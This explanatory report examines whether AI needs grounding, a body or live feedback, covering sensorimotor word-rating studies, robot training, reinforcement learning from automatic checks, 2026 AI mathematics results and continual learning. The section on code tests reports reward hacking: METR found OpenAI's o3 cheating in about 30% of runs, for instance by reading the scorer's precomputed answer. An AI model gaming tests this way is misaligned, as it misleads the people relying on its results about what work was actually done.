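In Harnad's solution, a learner needs the senses for only some words. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains that the senses first produce an iconic representation, a sort of copy of what reaches the eye or ear. It lets an animal or machine notice that two things look different, and by how much. Keeping only the features that separate one category from others produces a categorical representation, which lets the animal or machine recognise a horse as a horse. The word "horse" can then stand for that category. Once a learner has a basic stock of such words, it can learn the rest by combining them. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a sentence.

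Once the basic words are in place, a learner can therefore acquire most other words through language. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), a dialogue with GPT-4, Harnad calls this indirect grounding, as opposed to direct grounding through the senses and movement. He also distinguishes Turing's test of conversation from a harder one in which a robot must also match people's physical abilities and connect its words to what it can do.

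Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues raised this worry about language models in *Experience Grounds Language* (2020), when text-only training was starting to produce impressive results. They argued that words have meaning because speakers share experience of the world, and that researchers would have to study the physical and social setting of language as well as text.

Text-only training didn't stall early, although it was once reasonable to expect that it would. Models that have never had a body now write large programs and prove theorems, so that kind of reasoning doesn't require one. It is still plausible that models will misjudge the things people learn through their senses and movements, which is a narrower worry.

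### What language models learn without senses

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested this version on about 4,400 words. Thousands of people had already rated these words on 18 features. Seven features, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine something is, were not directly about the senses or movement. Six covered how much people experience something through each sense, including sensations inside the body, and five covered how much they experience it by moving a given part of the body. The researchers gave the same rating task to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and to Google's PaLM and Gemini.

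They then checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. The table shows the number of comparisons in which they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

| Type of feature | GPT-4 | Other three models together |
|---|---|---|
| Not sensory or motor | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
| Sensory | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Motor | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

All the models did worse on the senses and movement, but GPT-4 did much better than the rest. On sight, touch and use of the hands, its ratings matched individual people's better than those people's matched each other's, and it fell far short only on hearing. Agreement between individuals is a fairly low standard, because one person's ratings are noisy. Xu and colleagues also compared how the models and people grouped words by similarity, and in that comparison OpenAI's models agreed with people least on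 motor features.

The paper offers two explanations for the weakness on movement. People may rarely write about how they move, in which case more text about movement would help. Or they may learn these features mainly by moving, in which case more text might not help.

GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained on text alone. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on the features closely tied to vision, as expected if images help. Across the 18 features, how closely a feature was related to vision explained 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 and 26% of the variation in Gemini's over PaLM.

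However, the newer models differed from the older ones in much more than image training, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. They also report that DeepSeek-V3, an open model trained on text, performs about as well as GPT-4. They take this as further support for their conclusion about the senses, but it also suggests that better training on text can match the benefit of images. Image training also didn't help in *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025), where models that accept images rated visual experience no better than the others. In the same tests, Gemma-2-9B rated lemons at 0.01 for taste, while people rated them at 4.45 and GPT-4o at 4.49, so a bad score can reflect a weak model rather than the lack of a sense of taste.

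Models can also get much better at these ratings without any new senses. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini further on human ratings of English words. The correlation between the model's pattern of similarities between words and the human pattern rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.58 in English, so the model had learned more than a list of answers. Training only on ratings of the senses also improved its ratings of movement.

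This looks like Harnad's indirect grounding, since the ratings pass on what people have experienced. But training the model on similar material in a question-and-answer format hardly improved its ratings. The model may have learned more about filling in rating scales than about taste and touch.

The gap between models and people is much clearer in free answers than in ratings. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, asked 21 models to list whatever came to mind for abstract words such as "justice". They sorted the answers into types, such as feelings, social situations and word associations, and compared the mix of types for each word with the mix in people's answers. The best model's correlation with people was 0.38, while two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. Models gave more word associations and fewer feelings than people did,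 and larger models were not reliably closer to people.

When the researchers asked models to rate words directly on such dimensions, the best model came within about 0.1 of the human correlation, and larger models did better. So the models have much of the relevant information but don't use it as people do when they answer freely. This is a real difference from human thought, but it is weak evidence of lower intelligence because the test doesn't measure whether answers are correct, and a model that never associates justice with anger could still do excellent legal work.

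### The case for grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue directly against the necessity claim. They use grounding in much the sense given earlier, but by embodiment they mean only being present in physical space. From five established definitions of intelligence they derive four properties that together are enough for it. They then argue that an agent can have each one without a body:

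- Motivation requires a way to rank some states above others. The ranking has to refer to something outside the symbols, but that can be a digital environment.
- Prediction needs neither a body nor grounding, since language models predict text very well from statistics alone.
- Understanding cause and effect requires an agent to act and observe what changes. It can do this in any environment with consistent rules.
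- Learning from experience requires a measure of success and a way to improve on it. Programs already learn games such as Go this way to a superhuman level.

Ma and Narayanan imagine a language model that lives on a server, browses the internet, writes its own tools and has to earn a certain amount of money. It sells code, tracks which work pays best and changes its plans accordingly. A cooperative human transfers money and gets the model past checks designed to block bots, but contributes no ideas. They argue that such an agent could match the human at tasks of any complexity.

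The argument doesn't show that one system without a body can have all four properties at a human level, only that different systems can have some of them. Go programs learn from experience, for example, and language models predict. The imagined agent also relies on a human's body whenever its helper acts for it. Several of the real examples depend on people's physical work too. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from structures that biologists had spent decades measuring in laboratories. These examples show that the learner itself can lack a body, but people still had to interact with the physical world on its behalf.

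Ma and Narayanan argue that a system could in theory learn physical intuition from images and sound, and they cite programs that have learned about gravity from visual input. But they concede that this is extremely inefficient and that a body may be "the only tractable way" to learn it. They still conclude that intelligence does not need a body, because they deny that it requires physical intuition. Anyone who thinks that a generally intelligent agent must be able to predict whether a stack of plates will fall can accept most of their argument and reject this conclusion.

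#### The case that the body shapes thought

*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) describes the opposing view, that physical limits, the need for energy and the link between sensing and moving are part of intelligence. Much of the case comes from George Lakoff and Mark Johnson, who argued that people build abstract concepts out of bodily experience, as when we speak of grasping an idea, falling behind with work or feeling close to a friend. If they are right, a system without bodily experience may use these words correctly in familiar cases but go wrong in new ones.

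Experiments show that the body affects human thought. Dutriaux and Bottini (2025), in *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals*, asked people to memorise phrases such as "to take a guitar". Both blind and sighted people remembered fewer of the action phrases if they had learned them with their hands behind their backs. Damage to the brain's motor areas can also make it harder to process action words.

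Another argument is that a living thing must keep its temperature, energy and much else within narrow limits or die, so some things matter to it from the start, whereas a program gets its goals from people. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio argued that rationality depends on this regulation of the body. Ma and Narayanan reply that survival is just a long and difficult goal in a complicated environment, and that a hard enough goal in a rich enough digital environment could require as much intelligence.

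Both arguments help explain how people became intelligent, but they are weaker evidence that intelligence requires a body. People who hold their hands behind their backs forget a few phrases but still understand them. And if bodily experience organises our concepts, it has also organised the trillions of words people have written, so models can learn at least part of that structure from text, though it is uncertain how much is lost. *What General Intelligence Requires* treats embodiment as more contested than grounding or causal reasoning and adopts a moderate version of the claim, in which a body provides mental structures that training on language alone cannot. This is still stronger than the speed claim. Its supporters need to name a general ability that depends on those structures and that larger models keep failing to acquire, and abstract reasoning now looks like a poor candidate.

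### How much data a child sees

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has argued from quantities of data that AI will not reach human level by training on text alone. In 2024 he compared the largest language models of the time with a four-year-old child. The models had trained on about 10 trillion tokens of about two bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and some 2 million nerve fibres run from its eyes to its brain. If each carries 10 bytes a second, the child has received

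16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 fibres × 10 bytes = 1.15 × 10^15 bytes.

That is 58 times as much data as the models received, which LeCun rounded to 50. The data rate for the nerve fibres is very uncertain. LeCun later used one byte a second per fibre and 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each, which made the two totals about equal.

Raw bytes are also a poor measure of how much there is to learn, because one moment of vision looks much like the next. Streaming services compress high-definition video to around 5 megabits a second, and at that rate the child's 16,000 hours would take up 3.6 × 10^13 bytes. Text can be compressed too, and a model with a loss of 2, typical of the illustrative scaling law above, could store each token in about 0.36 bytes on average.

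| Assumptions | Child's vision (bytes) | Training text (bytes) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, 2024 | 1.15 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^13 | 58 |
| LeCun, later figures | 1.15 × 10^14 | 9 × 10^13 | 1.3 |
| Later token count, both compressed | 3.6 × 10^13 | 1.1 × 10^13 | 3.3 |

The comparison assumes that a byte of vision teaches as much as a byte of text. People choose what to write down, so a page about bridges may teach more about engineering than a year of looking at them, though much less about how to walk across one on ice. Blind children are a serious counterexample to the argument, since they receive almost nothing through those 2 million fibres and still learn to speak and reason. They also get data from touch and hearing, but if that is enough, the number of bytes reaching the eye cannot be what makes a child intelligent.

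Even if LeCun is right that text contains too little data, video could supply the rest. People upload about 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, enough to match a child's 16,000 waking hours in about half an hour. A model watching video can't choose where to look or push things over to see what happens, and that may matter a great deal for some skills. But that is an argument about the need to act, which counting bytes doesn't support.

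Children learn language from far fewer words than language models do. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read the text used to train GPT-3-type models. Having a body that moves through the world may be part of why children are so much more efficient. But evolution has also given them a brain prepared for learning, and adults talk to them about whatever the child is looking at or holding. Comparing children with models can't separate these causes.

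### Which way skill transfers

If having a body helps a system develop general intelligence, training on robot data should make models better at tasks unrelated to robotics. Most of the clear results instead show that training on general data makes models better at robot tasks.

In an early demonstration, Google's PaLM-E (2023), Driess and colleagues connected a 540-billion-parameter language model to a vision model and trained the combination on images and text from the web, with a small share of robot data. The model generated a plan in words from images of a scene, and separate controllers moved the robot. Training on the full mixture more than doubled its performance on robot tasks compared with training only on each task's own data.

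RT-2, which Google DeepMind released later in 2023, produced the movements directly, as tokens. It succeeded 62% of the time in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for its predecessor, which was trained without the web data. It could work out that a rock would serve as a hammer. But its developers reported that the web data had not taught it any new movements, only new ways to use the movements in its robot data.

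Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, found a similar limit in 2025 with π0.5, a model that cleans kitchens and bedrooms in homes it has never seen. When the company removed web data from the model's training, the robot became much worse at following instructions about unfamiliar kinds of objects, but its performance on ordinary household chores changed far less. Robots seem to learn what things are and what people want done with them from language and images, but they still have to learn movements mostly from robot data.

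By 2026, general-purpose language models led Playground's robot-control ranking, so general ability now helps a lot in robotics. The models' developers don't publish the full contents of their training data, which may include data from robots.

There is much less evidence that robot data improves general reasoning, and robot training has sometimes done harm. The smallest version of PaLM-E lost 87% of its performance on language-generation tasks during the combined training, while the largest lost only 4%. Robot data made up less than a tenth of the mixture, so it may not have caused most of the loss. In 2025 Physical Intelligence reported that attaching a new movement module to a vision-language model and training the two together damaged the model's existing knowledge. The company solved this by preventing the new module's errors from changing the rest of the model. The need for this protection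 suggests that robot data is not a rich source of general understanding.

These results come from small, narrow sets of robot data, so they can't rule out that far more varied data would help. Practice at acting can improve reasoning. *Play to Generalize* (Xie et al., 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model with 7 billion parameters on simple video games such as Snake. The model then scored higher on mathematics questions with pictures, although the games contained no equations or worked solutions. It learned something general by acting and seeing the result, but entirely in software.

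## Learning from live feedback in software

The model that practised on Snake needed interaction but no body, and most of the interaction that AI systems get today doesn't require a body either. A coding agent runs its program and reads the error message. A theorem-proving system submits a proof and gets a result of valid or invalid. Both receive information that no training text contained, because nobody had run that program or checked that proof before. If the learning claim is about live interaction in general, software can supply much of that interaction.

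### How a model learns from an automatic check

Suppose a developer wants a model to get better at proving theorems or writing code. One step of reinforcement learning goes roughly like this:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, say 16.
2. A program checks each attempt. For code, it runs a set of tests. For proofs, it is often Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of an argument.
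3. Each attempt earns a reward, for example 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The training program then subtracts the average reward of the 16 attempts.
4. The training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the better-than-average attempts more likely and the others less likely.

If two of the 16 attempts pass, the average is 0.125, so each success scores 0.875 and each failure −0.125. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing, so training needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

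A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts has a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. If it succeeds once in 1,000, that chance is 1.6%, and it would need about 700 attempts for a 50% chance. Every attempt uses compute, so a lab with more compute can make more attempts and get feedback on harder problems.

A lab also needs problems in a form that a program can check. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, got them from a language model. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that the model converted about a million ordinary problems into the formal language Lean, which gave AlphaProof some 80 million formal problems to practise on. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) reports that AlphaProof started from about 100,000 human proofs and went on to produce 100 million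 of its own. When AlphaProof could not solve a problem, it practised on variants of that problem and updated its parameters as it went.

### How feedback differs between fields

Few kinds of work have a checker as good as Lean. The table gives a rough comparison.

| Field | Source of feedback | Delay | Main cost | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | The rules | Under a second to minutes | Compute | Rarely, since the score is the goal |
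| Formal proofs | A proof checker | Seconds to minutes | Compute | The formal statement may differ from the intended one |
| Code | Tests and error messages | Seconds to hours | Compute, and writing the tests | Tests miss faults, and models can cheat |
| Office work | Managers, colleagues, customers | Hours to weeks | People's time | People approve work that only looks good |
| Long projects | Sales, profit, survival | Months to years | The whole project | Luck and other people's actions affect the result |

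AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours of training. That is about 1,400 games a second, faster than any office could produce results. AlphaZero used about 5,000 of Google's chips just to play the games.

Delay matters even when a lab can make many attempts at once, because each update has to wait for the results of the last. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained a small model on mathematics for about 7,400 steps. If each step had to wait a minute for results, the waiting alone would add up to five days. It would add up to 20 years with a delay of one day, and 142 years with a delay of one week. A system that learns from the consequences of business decisions will therefore have to learn much more from each result.

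Proof checkers are extremely reliable, but they only check a proof against the formal statement they receive. Someone still has to make sure the statement matches what mathematicians meant, and most open problems have no formal version yet. Left to Solve's *57,410 open math problems, attacked by AI agents* had stated only 1,939 of its problems (3%) in Lean. Without a formal proof, checking can be slow even for an expert. In *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher describes receiving an AI proof of a problem the researcher had posed years before. The researcher struggled to follow the proof and used AI to look for errors, but it found none. Proving the result again from scratch eventually seemed easiest.

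Tests for code are weaker, because a program can pass every test and still be wrong. A model may also find a way to pass without doing the task, and training that rewards the pass then teaches the model to cheat. METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30% of its runs on one set of AI research tasks. For instance, when METR asked it for a faster program, o3 wrote one that looked up the answer the scoring software had already computed.

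Products with many users can get quick feedback from people too. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, trains its autocomplete model on whether programmers accept its suggestions. In September 2025 Cursor described a scheme with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

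0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model does best by speaking up only when p is above 25%. Cursor said that a new version made 21% fewer suggestions and that programmers accepted them 28% more often. It could collect enough data for an update in about two hours. Acceptance is an imperfect measure of quality, though, since a programmer can accept a line that later causes a fault. And few products get millions of small decisions a day from their users.

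### Mathematics, where checking is cheap

Mathematics is a good place to test whether fast, reliable feedback speeds up progress. The hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of unpublished problems, consists of research-level questions whose answers a program can check. The best model scored about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* has since turned to unsolved problems for which a program can check any proposed solution.

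Also in September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the six Millennium Prize Problems that were still open. The problem is whether, under the standard equations of fluid flow, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on it.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company, after hearing rumours that two of the prize problems had been solved, set groups of agents to work on all the open ones and on some easier problems. It asked some groups for a proof and others for a disproof. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in around 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them this solution, and used its Codex tool to pass the most useful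 ideas between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first launch. Its agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote 130 billion tokens, or about 13 million per agent. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

A month later OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 have full solutions and another 27% have solutions to special cases. These results took far less effort. The average one used about three hours' worth of ChatGPT Pro compute, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between $100 and $1,000. Most of the results came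 from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026).

By December the effect on mathematics as a whole was large. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months, more than between 1992 and 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four. One of the 32 was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved on 20 November with internal Claude models.

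How often papers mention a problem is a better measure of its fame than of its usefulness. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in October that he knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's 372 results, though in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) he expects that people will find uses for some of the ideas once they understand them. In mathematics the proof is the finished product, but an engineer who designs a pump still has to build it.

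### How much is due to feedback and how much to compute

Automatic checking doesn't explain the Navier–Stokes search well. In OpenAI's account, Lean played no part until the agents had found the proof, when GPT-6 Astra spent 17 hours turning it into a form that a computer could check. During the search, the agents could run code and comment on one another's work, but a proof checker did not guide them. Any contribution from automatic checking probably came earlier, when OpenAI trained the model. OpenAI doesn't describe that training in its account.

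The mix of results also suggests that AI's success doesn't come mainly from being able to check each attempt easily. Counterexamples are often easy to check, because a computer can test whether they break the rule, so AI should be unusually good at finding them if easy checking were the main reason. But among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, according to djbinder. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 21%, among OpenAI's 372.

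Running a model with more compute clearly helps with the hardest problems. Leech and colleagues estimate that a typical October result took between 1 million and 20 million tokens, so the Navier–Stokes proof took at least 6,500 times as many. But most of the October results needed little compute, which suggests that the model's training mattered more than the number of agents. These low figures also leave out failures. The model made no progress on over 90% of its problems, and if each failure cost as much as a success, the cost per result was about 11 times higher, or $1,000 to $11,000. Even $11,000 is far less than a mathematician earns in a year in most rich countries.

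The effects of training compute and feedback are hard to separate because both grew at the same time. Training compute for leading models has grown about fivefold a year, or 6.5-fold over the 14 months in which the FrontierMath score rose from 5% to 97.6%. In the illustrative scaling law above, a 6.5-fold increase removes only a quarter of the gap between a model's loss and the floor. This suggests that reinforcement learning probably contributed to the higher score, but doesn't prove it, because a small change in loss can raise benchmark scores steeply.

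Labs could increase reinforcement learning quickly because they started with so little of it. Khatri and colleagues note that DeepSeek's R1-Zero model used 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and that OpenAI's use grew more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 models. From DeepSeek's starting point, a lab could raise this compute about 27-fold before it equalled pretraining. This catching up can happen only once, because when reinforcement learning takes up a large share of training, its compute can grow no faster than the lab's total compute.

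Compute also runs into a ceiling if nothing else improves. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) measuring how success on new mathematics problems depends on the compute used for reinforcement learning. For a fixed model and set of training problems, the results fit the curve

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, R₀ is the success rate at the start and A is its ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the success rate rises. If R₀ is 20%, A is 60% and B is 1, the success rate is 40% at C_mid and 56% with ten times as much compute. Another tenfold increase adds about three percentage points, bringing the rate to just under 60%.

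The ceiling on performance from reinforcement learning depends on the model and the training method, not just on the problems. A larger model reached a higher ceiling, and changing the numerical precision of one layer raised a small model's ceiling from 52% to 61%. A lab that sees reinforcement learning level off may therefore need to fix its method rather than add chips or feedback.

For proofs and much of programming, the supply of feedback depends mainly on compute and a stock of good problems. Writing those problems takes skilled labour, although AlphaProof's million translations show that AI can do part of it. Forecasters who list compute and live feedback as separate limits on AI mathematics are therefore largely counting the same limit twice. The two limits are distinct when compute alone cannot produce the feedback, for example when a customer has to try the product first.

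### Silver and Sutton's era of experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton want to extend this kind of learning well beyond problems with a clear answer. They argue that AI trained on human data can imitate people competently but probably cannot surpass them across many important subjects. By their account, developers have used up most of the high-quality human data, or soon will, and that data by definition doesn't contain new theorems or technologies. Synthetic data from a fixed procedure doesn't solve the problem, because a good enough model soon has nothing left to learn from it. Learning from experience solves it because an agent reaches new situations as it improves, which produces new data.

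They make four proposals:

- **Streams.** An agent should keep learning for months or years, and not start afresh with each conversation. A health assistant could follow someone's sleep and diet over many months and adapt its advice.
- **Grounded actions and observations.** The agent should act through computers, sensors and instruments as well as by exchanging text with a person. It might run code, use a website or operate a telescope.
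- **Grounded rewards.** Rewards should come from what happens after an action. If an expert scores a cake recipe by reading it, the agent can never find a better recipe that the expert would undervalue. If people eat the cake and report how it tasted, it can.
- **Planning from experience.** The agent should learn to predict the consequences of its actions and plan with those predictions. It need not reason as people do.

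To support the last proposal, Silver and Sutton imagine an agent trained on human thought from the past. An agent trained on writing from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on writing from 300 years ago might have explained them by Newton's laws. People moved beyond each way of thinking by testing it against the world, which an agent that only imitates people cannot do.

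To keep such an agent useful, a user would state a goal such as getting fitter, and a neural network would turn it into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. The network would then be adjusted according to the user's satisfaction. *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026) objects that the proposal leaves out the hard parts, namely which measurements should count, what to do when they conflict, and how to stop the agent from exploiting the reward. For example, if someone walks more but sleeps worse, the network has to determine whether that person is fitter.

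The same essay also objects that a reward discards most of what an event could teach. A failed test shows only that something is wrong, while an error message may show where, and a colleague may explain why. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, and only about 0.08 bits if the model passes 1% of the time. A message that identifies one faulty line in a 1,000-line program carries about ten bits. Language can therefore carry new experience as well as old knowledge, and an agent that asks questions and reads explanations could learn from far fewer attempts.

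Silver and Sutton partly anticipate this. They count conversation with people as experience, and say that experience and human data are not exact opposites. But they put reward at the centre of learning, and the Navier–Stokes search is a good example of what that leaves out, because its agents gained new experience through language. They made progress by sending one another messages, and OpenAI passed them written accounts of what other groups had found.

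The mathematics of 2026 gives mixed support to the diagnosis of human data. Models seem to have gone beyond imitation, as Silver and Sutton predicted, but they did so after extensive training on human text and apparently without a long stream of experience. More could also be derived from existing human knowledge than the diagnosis implies. One of OpenAI's October papers proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8, a huge advance over previous results. According to Leech and colleagues, the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

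Skills learned from checkable problems may not carry over to other work. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* pointed out in 2025 that reasoning models were much stronger at mathematics than ordinary language models but not necessarily better at questions of knowledge or creative tasks. A company can't test whether a strategy memo is right. If it trains a model on managers' ratings instead, it brings back the human prejudgement that Silver and Sutton want to avoid.

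### The case against synthetic data

Many labs hope to make up for the shortage of human data by generating more data. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* (2026), an interview with Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, Sutton calls this "a big mistake". The two have a commercial interest in this view, having founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn from their own experience.

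Javed argues that synthetic data depends on people, because some of it makes a model worse and a person has to decide which kind is useful. Javed asks who would generate the data if all the engineers at the big labs went on holiday. A lab using synthetic data to teach a drone to navigate by echoes, like a bat, would first need experts who already understood how to do it. It wouldn't need them if the drone learned from its own flights.

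Sutton bases his argument on what he and Javed call the big world hypothesis: the world is vastly more complex than any agent, partly because it contains many other agents. An agent must therefore always rely on rough approximations and keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in. Any program that generates data describes a much smaller world, and cannot produce, for example, what a particular investor is thinking during a meeting.

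One of the interviewers replied that some self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation, with apparent success. Javed answered that large teams of engineers built those simulators and kept correcting them against real roads, an effort few other tasks would justify. Simulators for robots raise the same problem. Javed accepts simulation but thinks an agent should learn its own simulator and correct it from experience.

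The argument is strong for investors and roads but weak for mathematics. Sutton himself says that in games and proofs "we know the model", meaning that the rules determine exactly what each move does. AlphaProof's practice problems were synthetic and a program checked the proofs, so neither objection applies there. Javed's question about the engineers is also becoming easier to answer, because AI already writes much of the code at leading labs and could design training problems too, although people may still have to judge whether the problems are useful for training. Even if models cannot learn everything from synthetic data, they may learn enough for many jobs.

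### Models that stop learning after release

Most models learn nothing permanent from their users. The developer freezes the parameters when training ends, and the model can then use new information only while it remains in the context, the text the model is processing. With continual learning, a model would keep updating its parameters as it worked.

In *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner* (June 2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that the main obstacle to AI doing ordinary office jobs was its inability to learn from feedback on the job. Patel had spent more than 100 hours trying to get language models to help produce the podcast, such as by rewriting transcripts. Their work was passable but did not improve with practice. In Patel's view, people are useful mainly because they build up context, study their own failures and find small improvements.

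Patel compared the situation to teaching the saxophone by letting each student play once. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes instructions for the next student, who has never touched a saxophone. Nobody learns to play this way, however good the instructions become. Patel also thought solving the problem would have dramatic effects, since copies of one model could do every job in the economy and pool what they learned. Patel has since come to expect advanced AI sooner because of rapid progress in mathematics.

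The analogy works best for skills that are hard to put into words. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem relied on written notes and messages for four days, and instructions were enough because mathematical ideas can be conveyed in writing. A new employee's sense of which clients need a phone call may be harder to write down. Much office work probably lies in between, and a model with a long context and good notes can do more of it than Patel found in 2025.

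Simply continuing to train a released model does not work well, because learning something new damages what the model already knew, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model's score on a set of general questions fell by 89% after researchers taught it new facts by updating all its parameters. When they updated only the small part of a special memory layer most relevant to the new facts, the model learned them equally well and its score fell by 11%. Even an 11% loss would soon add up if it recurred with every round of training.

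Cursor reduces the problem by pooling data from many users before each update. Javed accepts that this is continual learning but considers it inefficient, because a user who wants to teach the model one particular thing has to compete with every other user. An assistant at a single company gets only one stream of experience, and updating the whole model on each event would wreck it.

Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" and proposes two changes. Each parameter would have its own learning rate, which the system would also learn, so that most parameters barely moved when a new example arrived. The network would also keep adding new units with random starting values, because ordinary training reduces the variety a network begins with, and the network gradually loses its ability to learn. In 2024, Sutton and colleagues published a method of the second kind, continual backpropagation,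 in *Nature*. It kept networks learning through long sequences of tasks, but those networks were tiny compared with today's language models. Javed doubts that developers could add these methods to an existing model and expects they would have to train a new one from scratch. Oak Lab hopes to do this over the next couple of years.

In the meantime, labs can use the cruder solution of training again. OpenAI was still training its model during the Navier–Stokes search, and gave the agents a better version partway through. A lab that releases a new model every few months can include what it has learned from users, so for skills that many people need, frozen parameters cause a delay of months. Retraining fails for knowledge specific to one workplace, which the lab may never see and the company may not want to share.

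## What limits robots: data, compute or hardware

If a lack of real-world data holds AI back anywhere, it should do so in robotics. An AI system can practise writing code or proofs using mostly compute. A robot practising folding shirts also needs an arm, a shirt and about a minute for each attempt, and someone has to unfold the shirt afterwards.

### From demonstrations to practice

A robot foundation model is a large model that developers train on data from many robots and tasks so that it can control robots in general. Most are vision-language-action models. They take in camera images, an instruction such as "put the shoes away" and the positions of the robot's joints, and they output a short sequence of movements. Xiaomi's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes how the Chinese electronics company trained one:

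1. Xiaomi started with an existing vision-language model, which had already learned from images and text what a shoe looks like.
2. In pretraining, the model learned from over 100,000 hours of recordings of people handling objects with hand-held grippers. It learned to predict the gripper's next movements, much as a language model learns to predict text. Another AI model labelled all the recordings in about two weeks.
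3. In post-training, the model learned to move real robots and follow ordinary commands. This took about 10,000 hours of data, over 7,200 of them from Xiaomi's own robots. People usually record such data by teleoperation, which means controlling the robot remotely while a computer stores the images and movements.
4. For a hard new task, such as refilling a printer, Xiaomi trained the model further on about ten hours of demonstrations.

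All of this is imitation, so when small errors take the robot into a position that no demonstrator was ever in, it has no example to follow. If a robot gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from mistakes, it will complete a 50-step task only 61% of the time.

Robots can learn to recover from mistakes through practice. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* (2026) places reinforcement learning after training on demonstrations, followed by continual learning from use. A person or a program judges whether each attempt at the task succeeded.

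Live interaction therefore comes mainly at the end. Most of the data that robot developers say they lack is recordings, usually of people or human-controlled robots. This shortage is more like a shortage of text than a shortage of practice, so it only partly supports the learning claim.

### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. Like Brooks, Moravec explained it by evolution. He said sensing and movement have had about a billion years to develop, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and seems hard only because people are not yet good at it.

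Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, amended this explanation in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024). Erdil points out that a skill's age can't be the whole reason, since communication is also very old and computers communicate far faster than people. There must also have been strong selection pressure to keep improving the skill, as there was for seeing and moving. Erdil adds that the genome is far too small to specify the strength of the brain's 100 trillion or so connections, so evolution must instead have improved the brain's structure and the way it learns.

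Lack of data is a simpler explanation. People have published millions of programs, but hardly anyone records how they move each finger. Lambert (2023) observes in *Can robotics take off like GenAI?* that developers can't collect robot data from the web and usually have to create it. If the main problem is missing data, robots should improve quickly once companies have recorded enough. If instead people have much better ways of learning movement, robots may need far more data than any person does until researchers find better methods.

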